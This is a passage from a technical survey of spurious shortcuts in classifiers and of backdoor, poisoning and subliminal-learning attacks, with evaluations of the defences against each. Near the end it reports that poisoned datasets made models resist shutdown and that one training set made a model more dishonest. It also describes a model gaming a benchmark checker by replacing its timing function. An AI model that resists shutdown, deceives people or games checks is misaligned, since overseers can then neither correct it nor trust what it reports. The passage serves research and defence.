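Wang and Lu removed the cue from pictures before giving them to the trained classifier. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on pictures where the background agreed with the bird fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. Some fall is expected when a helpful cue is removed. They also measured how far the predictions were from those for a cue-free reference picture, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.36, compared with 0.89 for the untreated classifier. A perfect edit would score 0 by definition, so the remaining distance probably reflects imperfect editing more than any information about the cue retained by the classifier.

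Their own method repairs the network's internal values at a layer chosen separately for each picture, and raised worst-group accuracy to 93.8%. It requires the cue's location in each picture and training pairs of pictures with and without the cue, so it still depends on good edits. Alavi reached a similar 93.5% by training on exact background swaps, though the two studies used different networks and procedures.

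## When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Removing a shortcut can make a classifier less accurate on some inputs, even if the removal works perfectly, because the classifier may rely more on another shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Waterbirds and most other test datasets of the time couldn't be used to detect it because they had a single known shortcut, so Li and colleagues built two datasets that could.

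### UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

Each picture in UrbanCars is a composite of a car, a second object and a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training pictures, urban cars usually appear in places such as alleys, beside objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear in places such as forest roads, beside things such as cows. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of pictures, independently. Both therefore fail to match the label in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pictures, or 10 of the 4,000 in each class, according to *GRIT* (2025). The test set has equal numbers of every combination.

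Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when one cue or both were misleading, compared with accuracy on pictures mixed as in training. Worst-group accuracy would have hidden the effect, because it usually reflects only the pictures where both cues mislead. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
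|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Deletion, using background labels | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Deletion, using object labels | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Deletion, using both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

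The deletion method, called SUBG, discards pictures until every labelled group is the same size. When it used only background labels, a misleading background no longer reduced accuracy, but the drop caused by a misleading object more than tripled. The remaining pictures still contained the object cue at nearly full strength. Using both sets of labels fixed both problems, but balancing all eight groups left about 80 of the 8,000 training pictures, and accuracy on the ordinary mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

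CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, doesn't target any particular shortcut, but it nearly tripled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background.

EIIL uses a partly trained reference model to estimate which pictures go against the shortcut. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. EIIL therefore corrected for the background and made the object problem worse. After a second pass, it corrected for the object and made the background problem worse. Li and colleagues attribute this reversal to the object's growing influence, but their explanation is incomplete because the predictions by then matched both cues about equally often.

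ImageNet-W tests whether models rely on a shortcut that arose by accident in ImageNet. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by putting a similar transparent watermark on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models they tested.

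The Whac-a-Mole effect was usually weaker on ImageNet. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the drop in accuracy from unfamiliar textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but raised the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that rise amounts to three pictures. The effect was clearer with EIIL, which increased the drop in accuracy from the watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points.

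Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of one shared network. One final layer learns from unaltered pictures, and each of the others learns from pictures altered in a single way, such as by swapping the background. A small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On ImageNet, this reduced the loss from the watermark to 6.2 points and also reduced reliance on texture and background. Without the small classifier, the watermark loss was 17.8 points.

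Last Layer Ensemble needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone must know every type of shortcut in advance and have a way to alter it. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a later method that improved worst-group accuracy by up to 8% but requires shortcut labels during training. UrbanCars is still in use, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) treats it as much harder than CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, partly because a model must avoid two shortcuts at once.

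### A hidden cue takes over

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, found the same effect in text. They planted two cues in each of six tasks: a particular word or number that went with a label, and a match between the two texts in an item. They then trained BERT to ignore only the first cue by giving less weight to items where that cue revealed the answer.

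Before reweighting, BERT's predictions in a task about synonyms and antonyms agreed with the first cue 90.2% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 48.6%, close to the 50% expected if the cue had no influence, so a researcher who knew only about this cue would have thought the method had worked. But agreement with the second cue rose from 75.0% to 99.9%, and accuracy on items with neither cue stayed at about 67%.

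Deleting the items that contained the known cue did not prevent this. When Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the data, models relied on the hidden cue more after deletion than after any other method.

Removing a shortcut can't teach a model something it is unable to learn from the remaining data. One experiment tested whether BERT could learn a task that requires common sense once reweighting had removed the only planted cue. BERT scored 50.3% after ordinary training and 51.6% after reweighting, both close to guessing.

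### Adding up the cues

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to future work. Alavi later provided one, for a simplified linear model. Each input has a core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these points to one of two labels. If a feature points to the correct label in a share p of the training items, its salience is

log(p / (1 − p)).

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of zero. With enough data, and if the features are independent of each other within each class, logistic regression gives each feature influence equal to its salience. It classifies a group of items correctly when the total salience of the core feature and the shortcuts that point to the correct class is greater than the total salience of the shortcuts that point to the wrong class. The difference between these totals is the group's margin.

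Suppose the core feature is right in 90% of the training items, shortcut A in 80% and shortcut B in 95%. Their saliences are 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. These are the margins for items whose core feature is intact:

| Shortcuts removed | Neither misleading | Only A misleading | Only B misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6.53 | +3.75 | +0.64 | −2.13 |
| A | +5.14 | +5.14 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
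| B | +3.58 | +0.81 | +3.58 | +0.81 |
| A and B | +2.20 | +2.20 | +2.20 | +2.20 |

With nothing removed, the classifier is right when only B is misleading, because 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = +0.64. Removing A subtracts 1.39 and leaves −0.75, so the classifier gets this group wrong. B's influence hasn't changed, but the core feature alone is too weak to outweigh it. In general, removing a helpful shortcut stops the classifier from getting a group right if the group's margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience.

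Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, described a different mechanism, in which the remaining shortcut does gain influence. They studied models with more features than training items, where many sets of weights fit the data and training tends to find the smallest. For example, if a single training item has a target value of 2, and one core feature and two shortcuts all equal 1, the three weights must add up to 2, and the smallest solution gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one shortcut raises the other two weights to 1 each. In an experiment on celebrity portraits, removing hair colour as a cue for lipstick made a network less robust to changes in another cue, earrings.

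In Alavi's model, worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows. The worst group is always the one where every remaining shortcut is misleading, and removing any of them raises its margin. But the margin may not rise enough for the classifier to get that group right. In the example, removing only A raises the worst margin from −2.13 to −0.75. The classifier still gets that group wrong, and it now gets another group wrong too.

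A cleaner also doesn't need to remove every shortcut. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example, removing B is enough because the core feature's weight of 2.20 exceeds A's 1.39. The smallest sufficient set consists of the most salient shortcuts, so a cleaner with limited time should start with the strongest. Knowing when to stop is harder because it depends on how reliable the core feature is, which nobody can measure without first identifying that feature.

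### How many bad edits are too many

So far the example assumes perfect edits. In practice, a validator sometimes accepts an edit that changed the core feature, and the item then keeps a label that is no longer right. If this happens in a share δ of the training items, the core feature appears less reliable than it is. In Alavi's model, every group stays right as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

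where p is how often the core feature is right, R is the total salience of the remaining shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) turns a salience back into a share.

Removing B leaves only A, so σ(R) is 0.80 and the tolerance is (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.80 = 12.5%. At that rate, the core feature matches the label in 0.90 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.125 = 80% of the edited items, as often as A does, so it can no longer outweigh A. With both shortcuts removed, the tolerance is 50%. If only A is removed, the formula gives a negative number, so the classifier fails even with perfect edits.

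Unequal class sizes reduce the tolerance, because the classifier also favours the more common label. If one class makes up 40% of the example instead of half, the tolerance with B removed falls from 12.5% to 5.4%.

The tolerance can disappear if the training data has no exceptions to the remaining shortcut. Suppose every waterbird in a dataset has a watermark, no landbird does, and a program replaces only the backgrounds. In one picture, the editor accidentally turns the waterbird into a landbird, and the validator accepts the edit. The dataset now has a landbird with a watermark and the label "waterbird". A linear model that ignores backgrounds and fits every training item must classify this picture as a waterbird. It must then also misclassify every real landbird with a watermark, because in the simplified model these have the same features as the edited picture. If training continues long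 enough, the core feature ends up with no weight.

In Alavi's simulation, one such edit among 1,000 items reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The harm is usually smaller in real data, since a single genuine landbird with a watermark would restore some weight to the core feature. Penalising large weights also helps, because the model no longer has to fit every item. The simulated model tolerated up to five bad edits with a moderate penalty and up to 30 with a stronger one.

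### PEEL

Alavi turned these results into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn:

1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to pictures that the model has not trained on, and have a validator reject the edits that seem to change the core feature.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit moves the current model's score. Keep the kinds that move it more than harmless edits do, such as mirroring the picture.
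4. Check 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind, and drop the kind if its true error rate could plausibly exceed 15%.
5. Retrain the model on edited pictures. Repeat the process until no new kind of edit passes.

Step 3 uses scores because a shortcut can affect a model's score without changing its prediction. In one experiment, Alavi planted eight cues in pictures of cats and dogs. Changing one cue rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the cues in three of five runs, while the score test found all eight in every run.

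A simpler version of this dataset had four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.2% on pictures similar to its training data and 0% on its worst group. PEEL raised the worst-group score to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

The Whac-a-Mole effect was large here. When Alavi removed a helpful cue while a misleading one remained, accuracy on the affected group fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the direction the linear model predicts. In the version with eight cues, removing four lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Removing some shortcuts therefore didn't teach the network to ignore shortcuts in general.

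Contrary to one prediction, groups whose misleading cues were already gone lost 8.5 points when more cues were removed. Alavi attributes this loss to animals that the network couldn't recognise and had been classifying with the help of those cues.

Alavi also added a watermark to Waterbirds-style photographs as a second shortcut. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on photographs with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on photographs with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% without the background cue, to 85.8% without the watermark cue and to 98.2% without either.

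Partial cleaning was also fragile on these photographs. With only the background cue removed, bad edits in 5% of the training pictures cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%. After seeing the result, Alavi lowered the prediction to 3% to account for one class making up only 21% of the pictures. The corrected prediction fits, but it was not made in advance. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as bad edits increased, without the sharp threshold in the formula.

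### Exact edits and generated edits

Alavi then tested a version of PEEL that proposes edits by studying the classifier's own mistakes. Three of the six benchmarks are composites, so a program can replace a background, watermark or object exactly. For these, a language model chose from a library of three such operations. For the generated edits, the method used the image editors discussed in the previous section. These are the worst-group accuracies:

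| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method using group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one location per breed | 55.1% | not available | 73.2% | 80.1% |
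| Spawrious, two locations per breed | 34.1% | not available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

(Spawrious shows four breeds of dog, and the shortcut is the kind of place where each breed usually appears in training.)

With exact edits, the method beat every competitor that used group labels. But the library contained only operations taken from how the benchmarks were built, so the method only had to choose the right edit from a short list, and the result doesn't show that it could invent one.

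Generated edits better show what a fully automatic cleaner can do. They improved on ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but fell well short of exact edits wherever Alavi could compare the two. They also did worse than ShortcutProbe, which retrains a network's last layer without edits or group labels, on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%).

The main weakness was the editor, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often left the old background recognisable. It dates from 2022, so a newer image generator might narrow the gap. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the check in step 4 rejected every proposed edit in two of the three runs, and the method returned the original model. In the third run, the method kept edits to beards and stadium backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%.

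Repairing UrbanCars seems to have produced its own Whac-a-Mole effect. In the run that Alavi analysed in detail, the loss from a misleading object shrank from 10.1 to 2.8 points, but the loss from a misleading background grew from 8.3 to 12.1. Repainting a background usually replaced the object too, so the edits removed the object cue more thoroughly than the background cue they targeted.

In text, searching for shortcuts first was unnecessary. Alavi trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. With ordinary training, it scored 59.0%. Rewriting the training pairs in 12 standard ways, without first checking which ones mattered, raised the score to 64.7%. Choosing rewrites based on BERT's mistakes gave 62.8%. That search mostly confirmed differences of style. It never proposed word overlap, because it either examined single sentences or asked a language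 model to describe differences, and neither method detected the relation between the two sentences in a pair. It found negation, but in one run the filter classified negation as part of the core feature and discarded it.

### What the linear model leaves out

In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut leaves the core feature unchanged. This doesn't hold for a cue such as word overlap, which Joshi and colleagues argue combines with other features the task needs. Removing word overlap would also lower the core feature's salience, so worst-group accuracy could fall.

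The core feature's salience can also depend on which shortcuts are present during training. In the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, the shortcut suppresses the core feature while the network is still learning it. Something similar seems to have happened with the cats and dogs, where the network was not pretrained. Retraining only its last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. On the watermarked bird photographs, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer worked nearly as well as retraining the whole network (95.7% compared with 98.2%). Someone who cleans a dataset after training a model on it may therefore have to restart training from an earlier model.

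The formulas also assume that the program edits every training item and that every edit works. If only half of the edits to B in the earlier example succeed, B still matches the label in 72.5% of the items, which gives it a salience of 0.97. The worst group's margin is then 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.97 = −0.16 instead of +0.81, so the classifier mislabels that group. A 50% failure rate is realistic, given how often the image editors in Alavi's trial left the old background in place.

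Finally, the model omits cleaning artefacts, because each edit in it changes only one shortcut. An artefact would act like an additional shortcut with its own salience. After B is removed, the worst group has a margin of 0.81. If the edits left a trace that matched the label in 70% of the training items, its salience would be 0.85, which is enough to make the classifier wrong whenever A and the trace were both misleading.

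## Planted shortcuts and poisoned training data

Accidental shortcuts tend to be common, because they come from habits that affect much of a dataset. An attacker can plant a rare one that the usual checks will miss. Suppose half the items in a dataset are positive and half are negative, and an attacker marks 1% of all items, choosing only positive ones. The mark predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears, but only 2% of the positive items have it. A probe given only the mark ranks those items above every negative one and ranks the other positive items no better than chance, so its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Most auditors would take that for clean data. Yet a rare cue can determine a model's answers, as Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens found when they planted actors' names in 1% of their film reviews.

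A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data, and the trigger is the cue that activates it. The attacker wants the model to behave normally unless the trigger appears. An ordinary test set won't reveal the backdoor, because none of its items contain the trigger.

### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Many defences treat poisoned items as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics, where most of the data comes from a known kind of distribution and an attacker supplies the rest. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) objects that this approach requires a formal description of normal data, which nobody has for photographs.

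Khaddaj and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier label it a tennis ball. The ball fits most definitions of a backdoor trigger, even though nobody tampered with the training data. They also made the reverse case, a planted trigger that looks natural. They added hats to some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, and the trained model then tended to classify pictures containing hats as cats. Someone checking the labels on those cat pictures would find no errors.

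Two collections of cat pictures could be identical even though in one the owners put hats on their cats and in the other an attacker added the hats. No algorithm that receives only the pictures and labels can tell which is which. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make some assumption, stated or not, about the data or the attack. Lin, Tan and colleagues proved a similar limit for spurious features in general.

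The hat's origin may not matter for cleaning, since a hat shouldn't indicate a cat in either collection. But the tennis ball is the core feature of its own class, so a program that removed it as a suspected trigger would destroy that class.

### What earlier defences assume

Some defences assume that triggers are small, so they search a trained model for the smallest patch that turns one class into another and report a backdoor if it is small enough. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) show in *EX-RAY* that these defences can both flag clean models and miss real backdoors. In an untampered ImageNet model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. Backdoors can be missed because planted triggers can be as large as ordinary objects.

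Liu and colleagues studied models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by a US intelligence research agency. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. A scanner must allow larger patches to catch larger planted triggers, but when they raised the patch size limit to 3,200 pixels, one leading scanner could flag more than 400 of the clean models.

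Their own method checks whether a suspected trigger consists of the same features that distinguish the two classes, as the junco's beak does. If so, it counts the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of the scanner's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The method replaces the assumption about size with the assumption that planted triggers use different features from those that separate the classes.

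Other defences assume that poisoned items look unusual inside a trained network. Activation clustering relies on their internal activations forming a separate group, and the spectral signatures method relies on those activations standing out along a main direction of variation. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about such a defence can design the poison so that the activations don't separate.

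A defence called ISPL assumes instead that training on poisoned items doesn't help a model with clean ones. That is plausible when the attacker has changed the labels, but less so when the labels are still correct, because the model can still learn something useful from those items.

Some defences guarantee that a prediction will not change if the attacker poisons only a limited number of items. Typically, separate models train on different parts of the data and vote, so a few poisoned items can change only a few votes. This works if the features that matter appear in more items than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare, however, so extending the guarantee beyond a small number of poisoned items reduces accuracy.

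### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, among those that occur equally often. They define strength by what happens when one more training item has the feature. Let g(k) be the average output, on items with the feature, of models whose training data contained exactly k other such items. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the recorded label. The strength is

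s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

One more picture of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a model's performance on that breed, while one more picture containing sky changes little. A backdoor must fail when the training set has no poisoned items and work when it has all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

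Their detector works as follows:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset, and record every model's output on every item.
2. For each item, fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which other items were in the training data. The weights estimate how much each training item helps.
3. Search for a group of items that help each other unusually strongly, as poisoned items should. An exact search would take too long, so the program runs 1,000 quick searches for each of several group sizes and gives high scores to items that keep turning up in the results.
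4. Delete the highest-scoring items, usually 10% of the dataset, and train a new model.

The researchers tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. These are accuracies on test pictures with the trigger added, for four of the attacks:

| Defence | Changed labels, 1.5% poisoned | Changed labels, 5% poisoned | Correct labels, 5% poisoned | Correct labels, 10% poisoned |
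|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 10.7% | 41.9% | 52.1% |
| Activation clustering | 19.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 13.3% | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| ISPL | 86.2% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Strongest feature | 85.1% | 83.7% | 84.8% | 84.7% |

(The attacks also differ in other ways.)

Across all eight attacks, the new method kept accuracy on triggered pictures between 83% and 85% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. ISPL did slightly better on six attacks but worse on the other two, both of which left the labels correct. On one of those two, it was 13 points behind.

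The strongest-feature assumption failed at first on one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. The models were trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned items that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Strength then identified the poisoned items with an AUC of only 0.609. Training the models on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.993. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they had planted the trigger themselves, but a defender would not have known anything was wrong.

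The method also takes a lot of computation, since each setting required training 100,000 models, even for these tiny pictures. It deletes a fixed share of the data whether or not anyone has poisoned it. In a clean dataset, the deleted items would probably share some strong natural feature.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these methods look for a feature that some items have and others lack. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect that doesn't fit this picture. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs takes on one of its traits, although the outputs have no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

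1. Researchers instruct one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
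5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions 100 times each.

In one version of the experiment, the student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The filter had worked, leaving only numbers in the training data, but the student picked up the trait without any mention of wolves.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. To explain this, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly a single direction. In that particular model, the direction produces a liking for the animal and slightly changes which numbers the model chooses. A student that started as the same model learns to imitate the numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it acquires the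 liking too. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

Another model may represent the same animal by a direction that affects numbers differently. For example, shifting the model OLMo in its own trait directions made it worse at predicting the numbers from Qwen, a different model. The explanation also accounts for traits that fail to transfer. Shifting Qwen's activations directly failed to induce a liking for four of the 16 animals tested, and students did not learn to like any of those four from the numbers either.

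Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues saw the effect when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same general instructions before each conversation in training and testing, as was done with the student that mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure was 13.0% with no instructions in testing and 0.9% with different ones.

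Subliminal learning may not be just an artefact of LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) also produced it by training only a model's embeddings, the table that turns each word or word fragment into numbers. This worked even in Llama models that had shown little sign of subliminal learning under the usual procedure. So if one student model doesn't acquire a trait, the data may still carry it.

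### Removing a feature that no item shows

A slightly loaded die might land on six 20% of the time instead of 16.7%. A record of 10,000 rolls would reveal this, but no particular six could be attributed to the loading. Someone could delete sixes until the record looked fair, but only if they knew how often a fair die lands on six.

The number sequences pose a similar problem. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning typically use tens of thousands of examples. The researchers studied a simplified version in which the trait was a known shift in the teacher's activations. A student that received the teacher's full probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word or number) recovered the shift almost exactly from a few hundred sequences. Another student received only the tokens the teacher had chosen,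 each of which is a noisy sample of those probabilities, like one roll of the die. It fell well short even with tens of thousands of sequences.

Hu and colleagues show that the dataset as a whole can still identify the teacher's instruction. Suppose someone gives the original model a candidate instruction s and measures how badly it predicts the teacher's replies. With unlimited data, this loss is

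loss(s) = constant + KL(outputs under the true instruction ‖ outputs under s).

The KL term measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero only when they are identical, so no instruction predicts the replies better than the true one.

Searching every possible instruction is impossible, so the method, SALVE, approximates the answer. It first learns a string of numerical inputs that replaces the instruction, then has the model put that string into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping whatever predicts the data best. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A language model that proposed instructions from sample sequences and the scores of its earlier proposals never named the right animal.

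SALVE also worked on datasets that had no noticeable effect on students. When Hu and colleagues mixed the sequences with unrelated numbers, SALVE generally began to name the animal at about the concentration at which students began to change. The method was less reliable when the trait came from a direct change to the teacher's activations rather than from an instruction.

Finding the trait doesn't remove it. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who eliminated the effect when, during training, they ignored the tokens on which teachers with different preferences would disagree. This method requires other teachers for comparison, and someone who has an unbiased teacher could have it write new data instead.

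There is no visible cue to delete here, so a workable definition of "removing the feature" is that a model trained on the cleaned data should behave like one trained on similar outputs from a teacher without the trait. Testing this requires training a model, and the result applies only to the training procedures tried.

Poisoned data without visible cues is also a practical concern. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some of it can survive dataset-level screening and paraphrasing.

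### Provenance records and audits

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the trained model. A provenance record lists where each item came from and, for generated text, which model wrote it and under what instructions. In subliminal learning, this information isn't visible in the items themselves. But a record helps only if it is true, and an attacker who supplies the data may also supply the record.

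Filtering alone is a weak defence for very large datasets. *AI Integrity* (2026), an agenda for defending against backdoors, calculates that even if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could succeed by poisoning 0.00029% of the training corpus. Many filters that work well in controlled tests discard too much harmless data to be practical at that scale. The agenda therefore includes research on tracing a model's behaviour to particular training items and protecting the integrity of generated data.

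In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expert could predict the harm by reading the data. They used 64 small datasets that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They also mention an accidental case, in which a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to have made the model more dishonest.

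The participants, 21 machine-learning researchers, chose from eight behaviours that a dataset might cause. In 63% of trials, they named one that it did cause, compared with 50% for random guessing, which scored that high because many datasets caused several behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%. But when the model didn't name the behaviour that a dataset was meant to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. The model named the intended behaviour in 57% of trials and the researchers in 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

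An auditor can do more with access to the trained model as well as the data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, considered companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, tools for investigating each fine-tuning job and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They included eight attacks, in which ordinary content moderation found nothing wrong with the data, and five harmless jobs. The agent audited each one 20 times with each set of tools:

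| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| The data, questions, and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

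The training data was the most useful single source of information, partly because the agent could use it to decide what to ask the model. For instance, if the data contained a cipher, the agent could learn it and use it to write a harmful request to the model. Reading individual items was less useful when only 1% of the data was harmful, but summaries of the whole dataset helped the agent find that attack.

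Subliminal data had the lowest detection rate. When the agent did flag it, this was often because instructions to reply only with numbers looked like an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless jobs. Even if it is accurate, most alarms could be false in practice. If 10 in every 10,000 jobs were malicious, the best set of tools would catch about six and also flag about 100 harmless jobs. Combining audits may help. When agents could only inspect the data and question the models, a single agent detected 5.6% of attacks without any false alarms, while a supervising agent that reviewed ten such audits detected 49.4%.

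Some auditors have only the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five techniques that use only the model detected a hidden loyalty at most 3.3% of the time, whereas monitoring the training data did flag poisoned items. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a particularly hard case, in which the trigger is a whole type of task, so the auditor has no suspicious phrase to insert or remove. With no poisoned examples to study either, the auditor has to work out which task is affected and what the attacker taught the model to say.

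## Shortcuts in preference data and reinforcement learning tasks

Language models first learn by predicting large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them further on preference data and on tasks. Preference data consists of pairs of better and worse answers, from which reward models learn. Each task has a checker, a program that passes or fails the model's work.

When developers train a reward model, they usually assume that

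P(A preferred to B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the function introduced earlier that turns a salience back into a share. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. They then use reinforcement learning to make a language model produce answers with high scores. If length is a shortcut in the pairs, the language model can raise its score by padding.

A reinforcement learning task has no stored label. A checker produces one after the model has acted, so any way to pass without doing the task is a shortcut. In KernelBench, for example, the model must write fast programs for graphics processors, and the checker times them with an ordinary Python function. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that a model can replace this function with one that always returns zero, so the checker records an infinite speedup.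 Such a trick doesn't have to be in the data, because the model can find it by trial and error, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model for repeating it.

### Measuring what reward models favour

Long answers often contain more information, so comparing ordinary long and short answers can't show whether a reward model rewards length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o exaggerate an answer's length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used the double rewriting from RATE, so both answers in each pair had passed through GPT-4o. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority view was the standard.

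Four reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. They chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so a strong preference is not necessarily wrong. General language models acting as judges had a different weakness, choosing the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

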